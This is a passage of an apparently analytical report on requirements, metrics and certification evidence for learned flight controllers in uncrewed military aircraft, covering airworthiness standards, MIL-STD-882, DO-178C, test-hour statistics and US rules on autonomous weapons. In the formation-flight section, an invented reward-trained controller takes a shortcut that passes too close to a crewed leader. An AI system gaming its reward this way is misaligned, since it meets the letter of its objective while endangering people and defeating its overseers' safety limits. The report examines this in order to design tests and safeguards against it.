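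s_A = (1/N_M) Σ S_k for the software, and s_P = (1/N_M) Σ S_k for the human.

The ratio s_A/s_P compares the software's average score with the human's. If the software averages 0.81 and the human 0.90, the ratio is 0.90. It mostly measures the controller rather than the airframe, because a slow aircraft handicaps both the software and the human. To pass, the software must at least match the human on both mission success and handling-quality ratings.

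But averages of 0.45 and 0.50 also give a ratio of 0.90, and few commanders would accept scores that low. Young recommends checking the absolute values too, since two low scores may mean that the airframe doesn't suit the mission. The average can also hide the type of failure. If the score counts only the area covered, an aircraft that turns back halfway gets the same score as one that crashes there.

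Young then combines the ratio with the level of autonomy, Λ, into a single measure of intelligence:

I = c(1 + Λ)(1 − e^(−d·s_A/s_P))

where *c* and *d* are constants that the evaluator sets. This makes the measure worse as a requirement. With *d* = 1, a level 2 aircraft that matches the human pilot scores 1.90*c*, while a level 4 aircraft that is only half as successful as the pilot scores 1.97*c*. The less capable aircraft wins because it does more by itself.

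Young's other protocols are closer to Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person. Experienced pilots and drone operators watch tasks, half flown by people and half by software, and guess which was flying. They score each guess 1 for a semi-autonomous system, 2 for a fully autonomous one, 3 for a junior pilot and 4 for a senior pilot, so software scores well by resembling a senior pilot. Pittman's measure rewards the opposite, but both compare the software with people rather than with what its task requires.

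**Tracking error.** This is the distance *e(t)* between where the aircraft is and where it should be. Engineers often summarise it over a flight of length *T* as a root mean square:

e_RMS = √[(1/T) ∫ e(t)² dt]

Squaring the errors gives large ones extra weight, but a brief excursion can still disappear in the average. An aircraft that spends 599 seconds one metre off its path and one second 20 metres off has a root-mean-square error of only about 1.3 metres. If there was a wing 15 metres away, that one second could have caused a collision. A requirement should therefore limit the largest error as well. An aircraft can also follow a path into a hillside with no tracking error, so low tracking error doesn't mean the path was a good one.

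Totals can mislead as well. Johnson and Bershadsky studied flight close to the ground, where the aim is to stay hidden, and added up the fraction of the surrounding area from which an observer could see the aircraft at each moment. They simulated a small helicopter crossing a group of buildings at three heights and three speeds:

| Flight | Total exposure | Average fraction of area with a view |
|---|---|---|
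| 20 feet up, at 30 feet per second | 113.8 | 0.76 |
| 70 feet up, at 70 feet per second | 57.7 | 0.92 |

The higher, faster flight had about half the total exposure because it ended sooner, although at a typical moment the helicopter was visible from more of the area. Which figure matters depends on the threat. If a gunner needs ten seconds to aim, the longest unbroken view from any one place matters more than total exposure.

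**Time to decide** is hard to measure, partly because it's unclear when to start and stop the clock. If software proposes a new route in 0.2 seconds and the operator takes 20 seconds to check it, a contractor could report either figure. Speed also doesn't show whether the decision was right. According to the US Air Force, decision aids can make people take longer to decide, often without the hoped-for gain in accuracy.

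A better metric is the share of decisions that are both correct and made before a deadline set by the task. For example, two aircraft 4 kilometres apart and closing at 400 metres per second will meet in 10 seconds. If an avoiding turn takes 4 seconds, the software has 6 seconds to choose it. Deciding in 1 second instead of 3 adds some margin, but a wrong choice is a failure however quickly it is made.

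Testers measure the rate of human intervention by counting how often a supervisor takes over per flight hour or per task. Any claim of mission success needs this count, because a human may have rescued some missions. Young says that if operators were more involved than the stated level of autonomy allows, the evaluators should discard at least some of the runs or lower the level.

The number of takeovers depends on the supervisor's judgement as well as the aircraft's failures. Suppose a supervisor takes over five times in 100 hours. Replaying the flights in simulation shows that four of those situations would have ended safely anyway, and recordings show two dangerous moments that the supervisor missed. The aircraft therefore failed three times, not five. The takeover rate also falls when the flying is easy or when supervisors feel pressure not to interfere, so a threshold means little without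 fixed test conditions and a review of each case.

### Licensing software as people license drivers

Even good task tests cover few of the situations an aircraft will meet in service. *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (Tate, Grier and colleagues, 2016) proposes giving permission in stages as evidence accumulates. The work was done for the Air Force Research Laboratory by the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that advises the Pentagon.

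Their model is the licensing of teenage drivers. In Maryland at the time, a new driver who had passed written and road tests still could not carry most passengers under 18 without a qualified supervisor for the first 151 days, and faced limits on driving between midnight and 5 a.m. An accident restarted the 18-month provisional period. An uncrewed aircraft might similarly begin with daylight flights over an empty range, then fly at night, and only later fly near crewed aircraft.

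Tate and colleagues give a good reason to go beyond verification. The specification for a remotely operated vehicle defines the response to each input, whereas the specification for an autonomous vehicle defines how the software should work out a response. Programmers can therefore code a path-planning method perfectly and still have a vehicle that fails to find a path because the method was unsuitable. Controlled experiments can't cover every case either, since other people react to what the vehicle does, which multiplies the possible sequences of events.

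Their process for deriving requirements has six steps, which they illustrate with a driverless lorry:

1. Specify the whole system. The lorry must stop within a set distance of a red light, arrive on time, and drive only with its tyres between 50 and 60 pounds per square inch.
2. Separate the decisions from the actions. Deciding to stop at a sign needs its own requirement, apart from having brakes that work.
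3. List the changes that the system must adapt to. Some don't respond to the lorry, such as a closed road. Other drivers do respond, mostly in predictable ways. The hardest case is people who change their behaviour over time, including adversaries who learn.
4. Divide each decision among the components that support it, such as those that locate the lorry, detect objects and plan a path.
5. Choose the evidence for each component, from mathematical proof through laboratory tests to field trials. For a system that learns, testing continues after delivery.
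6. Map what each component needs from the others. If the stopping decision needs a sign's position to within a stated error at 50 metres, the component that locates signs must supply it.

The second step requires testers to observe a decision separately from the movement that follows. An aircraft may turn away from a threat because it recognised the threat, or because its route turned there anyway. *Autonomous Systems*, from the Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, lists "cognitive instrumentation" among the topics of a planned Pentagon test guidebook. The term suggests recording what the software perceived and chose as well as what the aircraft did.

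The process also uses three kinds of measure. A measure of performance is pass or fail, a measure of effectiveness is a matter of degree, and a measure of suitability gives the conditions in which the other results hold. A delivery drone that searches at random may pass on performance because it eventually finds the right address, but score poorly on effectiveness because its deliveries are late. The suitability measure might state that these results hold only in winds below a certain speed. A system that fails 10% of the time for no apparent reason is less dependable than one whose failures all occur in heavy rain, because a commander can avoid using the second system in those conditions.

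Combining licences is harder. Tate and colleagues describe a drone with one licensed component that works out the drone's position and another that plans paths along roads and around fixed obstacles such as trees and wires. Both components may have passed their tests, but the drone could still hit a moving car because neither set of tests included one. The framework calls for methods to detect such gaps, but leaves both these methods and a common language for writing the requirements as research problems.

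The comparison with drivers is also weaker than it looks. As the framework acknowledges, the rules for teenagers came from long experience with many teenage drivers. Examiners can also assume many abilities they don't test. A 17-year-old who parks well will almost certainly recognise a pedestrian in an unusual coat, but examiners can't assume the same of a neural network. Software does have one advantage, because every copy of a frozen controller is identical. One aircraft's record is therefore evidence for the whole fleet, until retraining produces a new controller with no record.

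### Stating what the aircraft must never do

Most requirements are positive, meaning they state what a system must do, while a negative requirement states what it must not do under any stated condition. Fasano and Silva (2026) argue in *Managing the Development and Integration of AI-Based Mission Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* that defence programmes need to write both kinds. Their Naval Postgraduate School thesis is about uncrewed undersea vehicles, which spend long periods out of contact with their operators, as a jammed aircraft might.

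Learned behaviour makes negative requirements necessary because training can settle on any available action that earns a high reward, including one that nobody mentioned. Trained agents do sometimes find tactics that nobody expected. A controller written as a list of rules does only what those rules tell it to do, so engineers may never need to write "do not fly between the leader and the tanker" if no rule sends the aircraft there. Fasano and Silva also conclude that positive requirements alone can't capture behaviour that is probabilistic or depends on context.

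Negative requirements, written as "shall not" statements, come from hazard and mission analyses and from legal and ethical review, and each traces back to a specific hazard or rule. Examples include staying out of restricted areas, keeping away from sensitive infrastructure and aborting when sensors degrade. Testers look for the forbidden behaviour in difficult scenarios and with faults introduced deliberately. They repeat the tests whenever the developers retrain the controller, because an update that improves performance may bring back an old hazard.

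The thesis also recommends a separate "sidecar" program that checks the mission software's decisions and blocks forbidden ones. Ideally, a different contractor would write it, so that the company rewarded for mission performance cannot loosen the limits. This is sensible, but the sidecar needs its own reliable information. If it uses the same faulty position sensor as the mission software, it may approve a flight into the restricted area.

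Safety engineers have long imposed prohibitions. Fasano and Silva propose that the programme office manage each one as a formal requirement, with a source, a test and an owner. They worked through a representative programme on paper but did not try the method on a vehicle, so it is unknown whether it would catch more hazards than existing safety analysis.

No test can cover "any conditions", so a usable negative requirement has to list the conditions under which it applies. Someone must also have foreseen the hazard to write a requirement against it. Prohibitions can also conflict. An aircraft that must not cross a border or come within 100 metres of another aircraft may be unable to obey both rules at once, so the requirements need an order of priority.

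### An example from formation flight

Suppose an uncrewed aircraft flies at the same altitude as a crewed leader, 100 metres to the right and 30 metres behind. On command, it moves to the matching position on the left. These numbers are also invented.

| | Positive requirement | Negative requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | The aircraft shall reach the new position within 15 seconds and then stay within 5 metres of it for one minute. | The aircraft shall not come within 60 metres of any crewed aircraft under the listed test conditions. |
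| Metric | Time to arrive, then the largest position error | Smallest separation at any moment, measured by independent instruments |
| Test condition | 50 changes of side, in level flight and gentle turns, with light and moderate turbulence | The same 50 changes, plus runs with the data link cut, a frozen position sensor, or the leader turning sharply towards the aircraft |

The designers train the controller with a reward for arriving quickly and staying in position, so it learns to fly straight across. At 20 metres per second relative to the leader, it covers the 200 metres in 10 seconds, settles into place and meets the positive requirement every time. But it also passes 30 metres behind the leader on every crossing, half the minimum permitted distance.

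A slightly longer route would be safe. The aircraft could drop back diagonally to a point 80 metres behind the leader and then move up on the other side. This route is about 224 metres long, takes just over 11 seconds at the same speed and never brings the aircraft closer than about 72 metres to the leader. It meets both requirements, but the shortcut earns a higher reward because it is a second faster.

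The designers should probably add a penalty for flying too close, but training may still produce a controller that sometimes incurs it. The testers therefore have to measure separation directly, whatever the reward was. They should also include a second crewed aircraft in some runs, because the controller could hold its position perfectly while that aircraft passes 40 metres away. The positive requirement is still necessary, because an aircraft could keep its distance by staying five kilometres from everyone.

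The authority could use the results to set the terms of a licence. If the aircraft keeps its distance in every run except those with a frozen position sensor, the authority might allow it to fly in formation only when the leader can measure the separation independently and order the aircraft away. Even 50 crossings without a failure would be weak evidence about a fault that appears once in 10,000, and testers need more failure-free hours as the permitted failure rate shrinks.

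## Safety requirements and the evidence they demand

If an uncrewed aircraft crosses from one side of its leader to the other 50 times without coming too close, testers can be 95% confident only that it comes too close in fewer than about 6% of crossings. Authorities want a rate thousands of times lower for failures that could kill someone, and test programmes rarely run long enough to demonstrate one. Authorities therefore rely heavily on evidence about how engineers designed, wrote and checked the software, and this evidence is hard to produce for learned controllers.

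Most of the rules come from four documents:

| Document | What it covers | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| MIL-HDBK-516 | Airworthiness of US military aircraft | Findings against a list of criteria |
| STANAG 4671 | Airworthiness of NATO countries' uncrewed aircraft | Compliance with a code adapted from civil rules |
| MIL-STD-882 | Hazards of any US military system | Risk assessments, plus analysis and tests of software |
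| DO-178C | Software in civil aircraft, often borrowed for military ones | Traces from requirements to code, and tests |

### How criteria become an approval

MIL-HDBK-516, the Department of Defense's *Airworthiness Certification Criteria*, applies to crewed and uncrewed aircraft. Revision C (2014) includes chapters on structures, propulsion, flight technology, system safety and software. The handbook is only a guide, and the cover of an earlier revision (2008) carries a notice not to cite it as a requirement.

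The U.S. Air Force's *AWB-100A* describes the approval process that gives the criteria their force. Each programme draws up a certification basis, which lists the criteria that apply to its design, with a standard and a method of compliance for each. A compliance report then records the evidence, the findings and the risks from any criteria that the design doesn't meet. An official can accept those risks, so a design that misses a criterion can still be approved.

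Revision D, released on 29 May 2026, separates the checks that engineers must finish before flight testing from those that can wait until operations, according to *USAF Publishes MIL-HDBK-516D, Airworthiness Certification Criteria* (2026), a notice from the consultancy Dayton Aerospace. In *Preparing for MIL-HDBK-516D* (2025), Dayton Aerospace had predicted that existing contracts would stay on revision C and new ones would use D, that each standard would have a measurable metric, and that most of the language about how developers should work would disappear. This last pair of changes probably helps learned controllers less than it seems to. Their development fits the old processes badly, but a metric for rare failures can take decades of flying to check.

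The US Air Force advisory *Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality* (2022), which covers every version of the handbook, cautions that learned controllers typically do not meet all the software verification expectations in Section 15. Programmes may need special architectures and a tailored set of criteria, and should consult the airworthiness office early. The advisory also warns that the usual tests and analyses may be insufficient for neural networks and "similar non-deterministic algorithms". A frozen network is deterministic, but the warning still applies to it.

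European countries use similar criteria. The European Defence Agency's *European Military Airworthiness Certification Criteria* (2018) follows revision C of the American handbook. STANAG 4671, a NATO agreement, covers fixed-wing uncrewed aircraft weighing from 150 to 20,000 kilograms at takeoff. Its later editions put the technical text in a companion publication, AEP-4671. The first edition, from 2009, treated an uncontrolled crash that could kill someone as catastrophic, and its guidance set a target of less than one catastrophic failure per million flight hours. That edition also excluded flights in which the crew could not predict the aircraft's actions, which may well exclude a jet that chooses its own manoeuvres.

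*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) found that most existing standards contain little or nothing on autonomy and uncertainty.

### Stability margins

The flight-technology criteria include stability, which engineers can measure without waiting for a failure. Each correction from a feedback loop arrives slightly late. If a correction for an aircraft's side-to-side rocking arrives half a cycle late, it pushes in the same direction as the rocking and makes it worse. Stability margins measure how far the loop is from that point.

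Engineers can add a small oscillation of frequency ω to the loop and measure the oscillation that returns. The loop response *L*(iω) gives the returning oscillation's size relative to the original and its phase, the shift in timing in degrees of a cycle.

Gain margin = 1 / |*L*(iω₁)|, where ω₁ is the frequency at which the phase is −180°.

Phase margin = 180° + phase of *L*(iω₂), where ω₂ is the frequency at which |*L*| = 1.

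The gain margin is the factor by which the loop's strength could increase before oscillations stop dying out. The phase margin is how much extra lag the loop could take on before the same thing happens. MIL-DTL-9490E, the Pentagon's general specification for flight control systems in piloted aircraft, requires a gain margin of at least 6 decibels (a factor of about two) and a phase margin of at least 45° for most motions of the aircraft as a whole at normal operating speeds. It requires 8 decibels and 60° for bending of the structure because engineers generally know less about it.

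Take a simple controller that holds the wings level. For each degree of error in bank angle it commands a roll of 5 degrees per second, and the aircraft responds after 0.15 seconds. The loop response is

*L*(iω) = 5e^(−0.15iω) / (iω)

The open-loop gain is 1 at 5 radians per second, where the phase is −133°, so the phase margin is 47°. The phase reaches −180° at 10.5 radians per second, where the gain is 0.48, so the gain margin is about 2.1, or 6.4 decibels. The controller passes with these margins, but if a slower computer adds 0.05 seconds of delay, they drop to about 33° and 3.9 decibels and the controller fails, even though the aircraft still flies steadily.

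Engineers can calculate margins for a frozen network too, by measuring how its output responds to small changes around a given flight condition. But this response varies from one condition to the next. With gain scheduling, engineers know how the computer interpolates between the entries in its table, but a network could have ample margin at two neighbouring test points and too little between them. Margins also describe only small disturbances, so they provide little evidence about recovery from a violent upset.

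### How MIL-STD-882 treats software

MIL-STD-882 is the Pentagon's standard for system safety. The U.S. Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) contains the current version, revision E with a change from September 2023. According to AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, engineers must include hazards from autonomy, artificial intelligence and uncrewed systems in the safety process. A Pentagon working group has been reviewing the standard. According to slides from the industry association NDIA, the group's options include revising the standard, cancelling it, or replacing it with a non-government standard.

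For most hazards, engineers combine the severity of an accident with its probability. Severity has four categories. An accident is catastrophic if it could cause a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of $10 million or more. Critical accidents include those that could cause a permanent partial disability or a loss of $1 million to $10 million. The remaining categories, marginal and negligible, cover smaller injuries and losses.

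The method differs for software because its failure probability is hard to estimate. If engineers run 100 bearings until they wear out, they learn how long the next one will probably last. Software doesn't wear out, and every copy has the same defects, which appear whenever the right conditions arise. According to the standard, as quoted by the testing-tool company LDRA, software reliability "cannot be estimated in the same manner as hardware". Guidance from the Department of Defense (2023) adds that limited time and budgets make it difficult to find every root cause during development. The guidance relates the likelihood of a failure to how detectable the defect is, whether anything controls the failure and how rigorous the tests are.

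Engineers therefore replace probability with the software's degree of control over the hazard. Slides from NDIA set out the sequence. Engineers identify a hazard, work out how much control the software has over it, combine that with the severity to get a criticality index, and then carry out the tasks that the index demands. The combinations are as follows, with 1 the most demanding index:

| Software's control over the hazard | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
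|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous: nothing can step in reliably before the accident | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous: an independent safeguard or an operator has time to step in | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant and fault-tolerant: something else must complete the command, with independent protection against each hazard | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential: the software informs an operator's decision | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
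| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

"Autonomous" here does not refer to planning or intelligence. Even an ordinary inner loop with no learning is in the first category if a fault in it could destroy the aircraft before anything else could react.

Software that flies an uncrewed jet 100 metres from a crewed fighter could cause a collision, which is a catastrophic hazard. If a fault sends the jet towards the fighter at 20 metres per second, it would reach the fighter in five seconds. In that time, an operator on the ground would have to notice the fault, decide what to do and send a command over a link with its own delay, so the engineers should probably not count on the operator to prevent a collision. The software then has autonomous control over a catastrophic hazard, so its index is 1.

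For this index, engineers must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. They check the requirements for missing cases, such as what the jet should do if it loses sight of the fighter. They check the architecture to see whether one broken position sensor could mislead both the controller and its safeguard. The design analysis covers the calculations and their timing, and the code analysis looks for errors such as metres in place of feet or a division by zero. The tests include deliberately broken inputs and missing commands. An index of 2 drops the code analysis, an index of 3 also drops the design analysis, and an index of 4 requires only the safety tests. The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018) gives developers more detailed guidance.

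Code analysis works poorly for a learned controller, because reading the code that multiplies the weights reveals almost nothing about what the weights do. The standard does not forbid such a controller, however. If the programme leaves the tasks for index 1 incomplete, engineers record the software's contribution to risk as high, and the programme manager must either pay for the missing work or seek formal acceptance of a high risk. A senior official could accept that risk and approve the controller with much less evidence than usual.

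An independent safeguard can reduce the demand on the controller, but does not automatically do so. In the table, semi-autonomous control over a catastrophic hazard still has an index of 1. For each hazard, engineers have to show that other equipment can prevent a controller failure from causing an accident.

Costello and Adams observed that certification already relies on human responsibility. Alves, Bhatt and colleagues (2018), in *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, consider this reliance on a human safeguard a difficulty even for airliners with fewer pilots. The difficulty is greater when the nearest pilot is in another aircraft.

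### Tracing requirements to code

DO-178C provides a more detailed method for checking software. RTCA, an American standards body, published it in 2011 with its European counterpart. *AC 20-115D*, a circular from the FAA, the US civil aviation regulator, describes guidance that covers planning, development, verification and quality assurance. Military contractors often use DO-178C because their suppliers also build civil equipment. LDRA's *The Adoption of DO-178C in Military Applications* cautions that it is not identical to the practices in the military handbooks.

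The amount of work depends on the consequences of a failure, from level A (catastrophic) to level E (no effect on safety). At level A, engineers trace each requirement through several layers of detail. For the formation aircraft, the chain might be:

1. The aircraft shall not come within 60 metres of a crewed aircraft.
2. If the measured separation is below 80 metres and shrinking, the software shall command a turn away within 0.2 seconds.
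3. The software shall calculate the closing speed from successive measurements of separation, 0.05 seconds apart.
4. A few lines of source code perform this calculation and issue the command.

The traces have to work in both directions to reveal requirements the programmers forgot to implement and code that no requirement calls for. Testers then write tests from the requirements, not from the code, so that the tests don't repeat a programmer's misunderstanding. Mobility Engineering's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* notes that these functional tests also cover illegal inputs and abnormal conditions.

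Structural coverage analysis measures how much of the code those tests exercised. Level C requires the tests to execute every statement. Level B adds that every decision must come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). NASA's *Code Coverage for Safety Critical Software* defines MC/DC as also requiring each condition to independently affect the outcome. NASA requires 100% MC/DC for its own safety-critical software unless its technical authorities approve an exception.

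Suppose the software commands a turn if the other aircraft is close (A) and approaching (B), or if an operator orders a turn (C). The decision is (A and B) or C.

| Test | A: close | B: approaching | C: ordered | Turn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | False | Yes |
| 2 | False | True | False | No |
| 3 | True | False | False | No |
| 4 | True | False | True | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, tests 1 and 3 only in B, and tests 3 and 4 only in C. Each change reverses the result, so these four of the eight possible combinations achieve MC/DC. Tests 1 and 3 alone would satisfy level B, but testers who ran only those might never notice that a programmer had left out the operator's order.

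If the tests leave some code unexecuted, the engineers have to find out why. A test or requirement may be missing, or the code may be unreachable and need removing. Coverage therefore checks the requirements as well as the tests. But this is still verification, not validation, so every test can pass even if 60 metres is too close for safe flight in turbulence.

With a neural network, the chain breaks near the bottom because individual weights cannot be traced to written requirements. The Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025), a notice from Britain's military air-safety regulator, likewise places the main differences from traditional software in the low-level requirements and their verification. According to the notice, fixed rules cannot currently resolve these differences without help from the system's architecture.

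### Three million hours without a failure

Could a long enough test replace this evidence? Suppose failures occur at random at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of flying *T* hours without one is

P(no failures) = e^(−λT)

The tester wants to show that λ is below some limit *r*. A controller exactly at the limit would survive the test by luck with probability e^(−rT), and a worse controller would have less chance. For 95% confidence, this probability must be no more than 5%:

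e^(−rT) ≤ 0.05

*T* ≥ ln(20) / *r* ≈ 3 / *r*

The table applies this to a fleet that flies 30,000 hours a year:

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free hours | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | About 5 weeks |
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 1 year |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 10 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 hours | 3,000,000 | 100 years |

If one failure occurs during testing, the required test flying rises to about 4.7/*r*, or 158 years for the last row, even if the failure was bad luck. The calculation is also optimistic, because it assumes that testers notice every failure and that test flights resemble real service. For example, three million hours of calm flying reveal little about how a system will perform in combat with jammed navigation.

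Simulation accumulates hours much faster. A thousand computers, each running ten times faster than real time, would simulate three million hours in 300 hours. But none of those simulated hours would include a gust or sensor fault that the model omits.

A more promising approach is to concentrate testing on rare conditions. If a position sensor freezes once in 1,000 hours, and the controller crashes the aircraft in fewer than one in 1,000 of those cases, sensor freezes will cause less than one crash per million hours. Testers can check the second figure with about 3,000 deliberate freezes. This requires far less testing, provided that engineers know which conditions are dangerous and how often each occurs. With conventional software, they can use the code to help find those conditions, but a neural network may fail at a combination of speed and bank angle that looks ordinary.

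Conventional software can't complete a three-million-hour test before it enters service either. The Military Aviation Authority says that exhaustive testing is infeasible for AI, "as with conventional complex" programmable equipment, and does not replace proper assurance during development. For a conventional controller, that assurance can come from traces, code reviews and coverage results. The substitutes for a learned controller, which include evidence about the training data, robustness tests and analysis of the network itself, are much weaker. This difference in evidence, rather than the length of the test, is the reason to treat learned controllers differently.

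The authority also suggests asking for a performance target equivalent to that of the replaced method, where that target is acceptable. This is fair, but if the old controller's accepted rate is one failure per million hours, demonstrating an equivalent rate by testing alone still takes three million hours.

### Why the hours do not carry over after retraining

If a frozen controller did complete its three million hours and the developers then retrained it to handle a new sensor, those hours would be evidence about the old function, π(x; θ), and the new weights θ′ define a different one. The two functions may give nearly identical commands in most situations and quite different ones in a few. Even small differences can grow in flight and take the aircraft into states the old controller never reached.

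Conventional software changes too, but engineers can trace an altered line to the requirements and functions that depend on it. If they can show, for example, that a change affects the software's behavior only in heavy rain, which makes up 1% of flight time, most of the earlier evidence still applies. To keep the added risk below one failure per million flight hours, the changed function must fail less than once in 10,000 hours of heavy rain. Showing this takes 30,000 hours in heavy rain, which is still a lot but a hundredth of the original total.

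Retraining usually adjusts many weights at once, and each weight can influence commands in every kind of weather. Comparing old and new outputs on recorded flights helps find differences, but it does not prove that the outputs agree on other flights.

Hours flown before retraining still provide some evidence about the retrained controller. If a training process had produced 20 controllers in a row with good service records, the authority would have some reason to trust the next one. But those records are evidence about the process, which could still produce a bad controller in a single retraining run.

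Frequent updates leave little time to build a flight record for each version. If the fleet receives a new controller every six months, each version flies only 15,000 hours. Even if no failures occur in that time, the record rules out only failure rates above one in 5,000 hours. Rapid updates therefore suit mission software better than flight software. The British authority recommends that early applications use models that stay fixed during integration and operation.

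### Can expendable aircraft accept more risk?

Uncrewed aircraft carry no one, and the cheaper ones are built partly so that commanders can accept losing them, so it seems unreasonable to demand the same evidence as for a crewed fighter. The Military Aviation Authority's guidance partly reflects this reasoning. Under it, the level of scrutiny depends on the risk to the life of people around and beneath the aircraft, its technical characteristics and how its operators will use it.

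Raising the acceptable rate of losing control from once per million hours to once per 10,000 hours cuts the failure-free hours needed as evidence from three million to 30,000. Whether the rate should be raised depends on what is nearby when the controller fails.

In this example, all the inputs are invented. An aircraft costs $8 million, and an uncontrolled crash kills anyone unsheltered within an area of 1,000 square metres. Over a closed range with one person per 100 square kilometres, a crash kills 0.00001 people on average. Over a town with 3,000 people per square kilometre, three people are in the area, buildings protect two of them, and one dies. When the aircraft flies beside a crewed fighter, one loss of control in 20 leads to a collision that kills the fighter's pilot. The table shows what it would take to keep deaths below one per million flight hours.

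| | Closed range | Over a town | Beside a crewed fighter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity under MIL-STD-882 | Critical, because of the $8 million loss | Catastrophic | Catastrophic |
| Software's control | Semi-autonomous: a range officer can end the flight | Autonomous: ending the flight may still drop the aircraft on the town | Autonomous: too little time to react |
| Criticality index | 2 | 1 | 1 |
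| Average deaths per loss of control | 0.00001 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Highest acceptable rate of losing control | 1 in 10 hours | 1 in 1,000,000 hours | 1 in 50,000 hours |
| Failure-free hours needed | 30 | 3,000,000 | 150,000 |

On the range, safety requirements hardly limit the controller, although an aircraft that crashed every ten hours would be too expensive to operate. Showing that the aircraft meets a budget limit of one loss per 1,000 hours would take 3,000 failure-free hours. The rules treat an aircraft as expendable only if it is fairly cheap. If this one cost $12 million instead of $8 million, the standard would class its loss as catastrophic even if nobody were hurt, and the index would rise to 1.

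The expendable-aircraft argument is therefore sound on a closed range, if something reliable keeps the aircraft inside it. The argument is much weaker for a Collaborative Combat Aircraft, which flies beside crewed fighters and may cross inhabited land on the way. The same aircraft running the same software can need a hundred times more evidence for one part of a flight than for another.

In war, if enemy missiles destroy one aircraft in every 100 sorties, a software failure once in 10,000 hours adds little to the losses, and a commander may reasonably accept it to keep a pilot out of danger. But most military flying in peacetime is training, where there are no enemy missiles and software failures make up a larger share of the risk. A failure also endangers the crew of any fighter flying alongside, and the price of the uncrewed jet does not account for that risk.

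Treating losses as independent can also understate the risk, because all the aircraft in a fleet may carry the same frozen controller. One unexpected form of jamming could then bring down several within minutes. A force that can replace one aircraft a month may be unable to replace twelve lost in an afternoon, and it would probably ground the rest until someone found the cause.

These calculations also cover only accidents. MIL-STD-882 defines a mishap as an event that causes unintentional death, injury or damage, which excludes an enemy pilot's death from a missile that worked as intended. Harm to bystanders is less clearly outside the standard, and *Civilian Harm Mitigation Response Action Plan & Military-Standard-882E* (Hales, 2023) connects the standard's 2023 change with the Pentagon's plan for reducing civilian harm. The weapons reviewers judge whether the aircraft should have fired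 at all.

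## Rules on weapons and human judgement

An aircraft can meet every flight safety requirement and still attack the wrong vehicle. The main American rules meant to prevent this are in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. The latest public version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers the design, testing and use of weapon systems that partly or fully automate finding and attacking targets. It doesn't apply to unarmed aircraft, so a jet that carries only sensors is probably outside it, even if its software recommends targets to a crewed fighter. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that such targeting software should itself count as a weapon system.

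It is not entirely clear whether the 2023 text is still in force. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises US lawmakers, was still treating it as the Pentagon's policy in March 2026. In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive by 3 September and a review every year. No revised directive seems to have become public by late October. The Pentagon could have issued one without announcing it, since NDTV reports that it approved its new targeting doctrine in April without telling the public.

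The memorandum calls for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. It does not mention human judgement over the use of force, which is the central requirement of the 2023 text. It is unclear whether the rewrite will keep that requirement.

### Who selects the target

The Department of Defense classifies weapon systems mainly by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. An operator-supervised system is an autonomous one designed to let operators stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage, including when the weapon fails. A semi-autonomous system is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A specific group can be a particular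 flight of enemy aircraft but not a type of aircraft.

These categories have little to do with flying, and they differ from MIL-STD-882's categories of software control.

A drone that flies itself but fires only on a pilot's order is semi-autonomous if the pilot selects the target. Its software may find, identify and track possible targets, rank them and time the shot. The Fury's test shot in July appears to meet this definition, since a human operator authorised it. But if the pilot orders the drone to shoot down any fighter of a certain type, the software selects the target, and the drone is an autonomous weapon. A drone needs approval as an autonomous weapon if any of its modes is intended to let the software select targets, even if commanders plan to use the pilot-ordered mode most of the time.

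A drone that selects its own targets is autonomous, even if a person approved the area in which it selects them. If an operator can watch each attack and cancel it in time, the drone is operator-supervised but still autonomous. Whether the operator has enough time depends on the workload. If ten seconds pass between the drone's choice of target and its shot, and an operator needs four seconds to check the choice, one operator can comfortably supervise one drone. Checking five simultaneous choices would take 20 seconds, twice the time available.

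Whether a drone that loses its data link after approval still counts as semi-autonomous depends on what the operator approved. If the operator selected a particular radar, the drone can continue and remain semi-autonomous, much like a "fire and forget" missile. If that radar has moved and the drone finds two similar ones nearby, picking one could amount to a new selection. When a weapon can't complete an engagement within the commander's limits, the directive requires it to end the engagement or get more input from an operator. Without a link, the drone can only end the engagement. The 2012 version explicitly barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed aircraft from selecting new targets after losing contact. The 2023 version omits this explicit ban, but its definition of "semi-autonomous" leads to the same result.

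If the operator approved only an area, the drone was already autonomous before the link dropped, and now nobody can stop it. By definition, operators of an operator-supervised system must be able to intervene even when the weapon fails, and the directive counts jamming and degraded communications as causes of failure. On a strict reading, then, a drone is operator-supervised only if it stops attacking when the link drops.

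### What the controller must do

An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. The Department of Defense's definition includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. Designers must minimise the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to such engagements. "Minimise" means reducing the risk to an acceptable level while still achieving the mission. It explicitly does not mean reducing the risk to the lowest possible level, which a weapon could achieve by never attacking anything.

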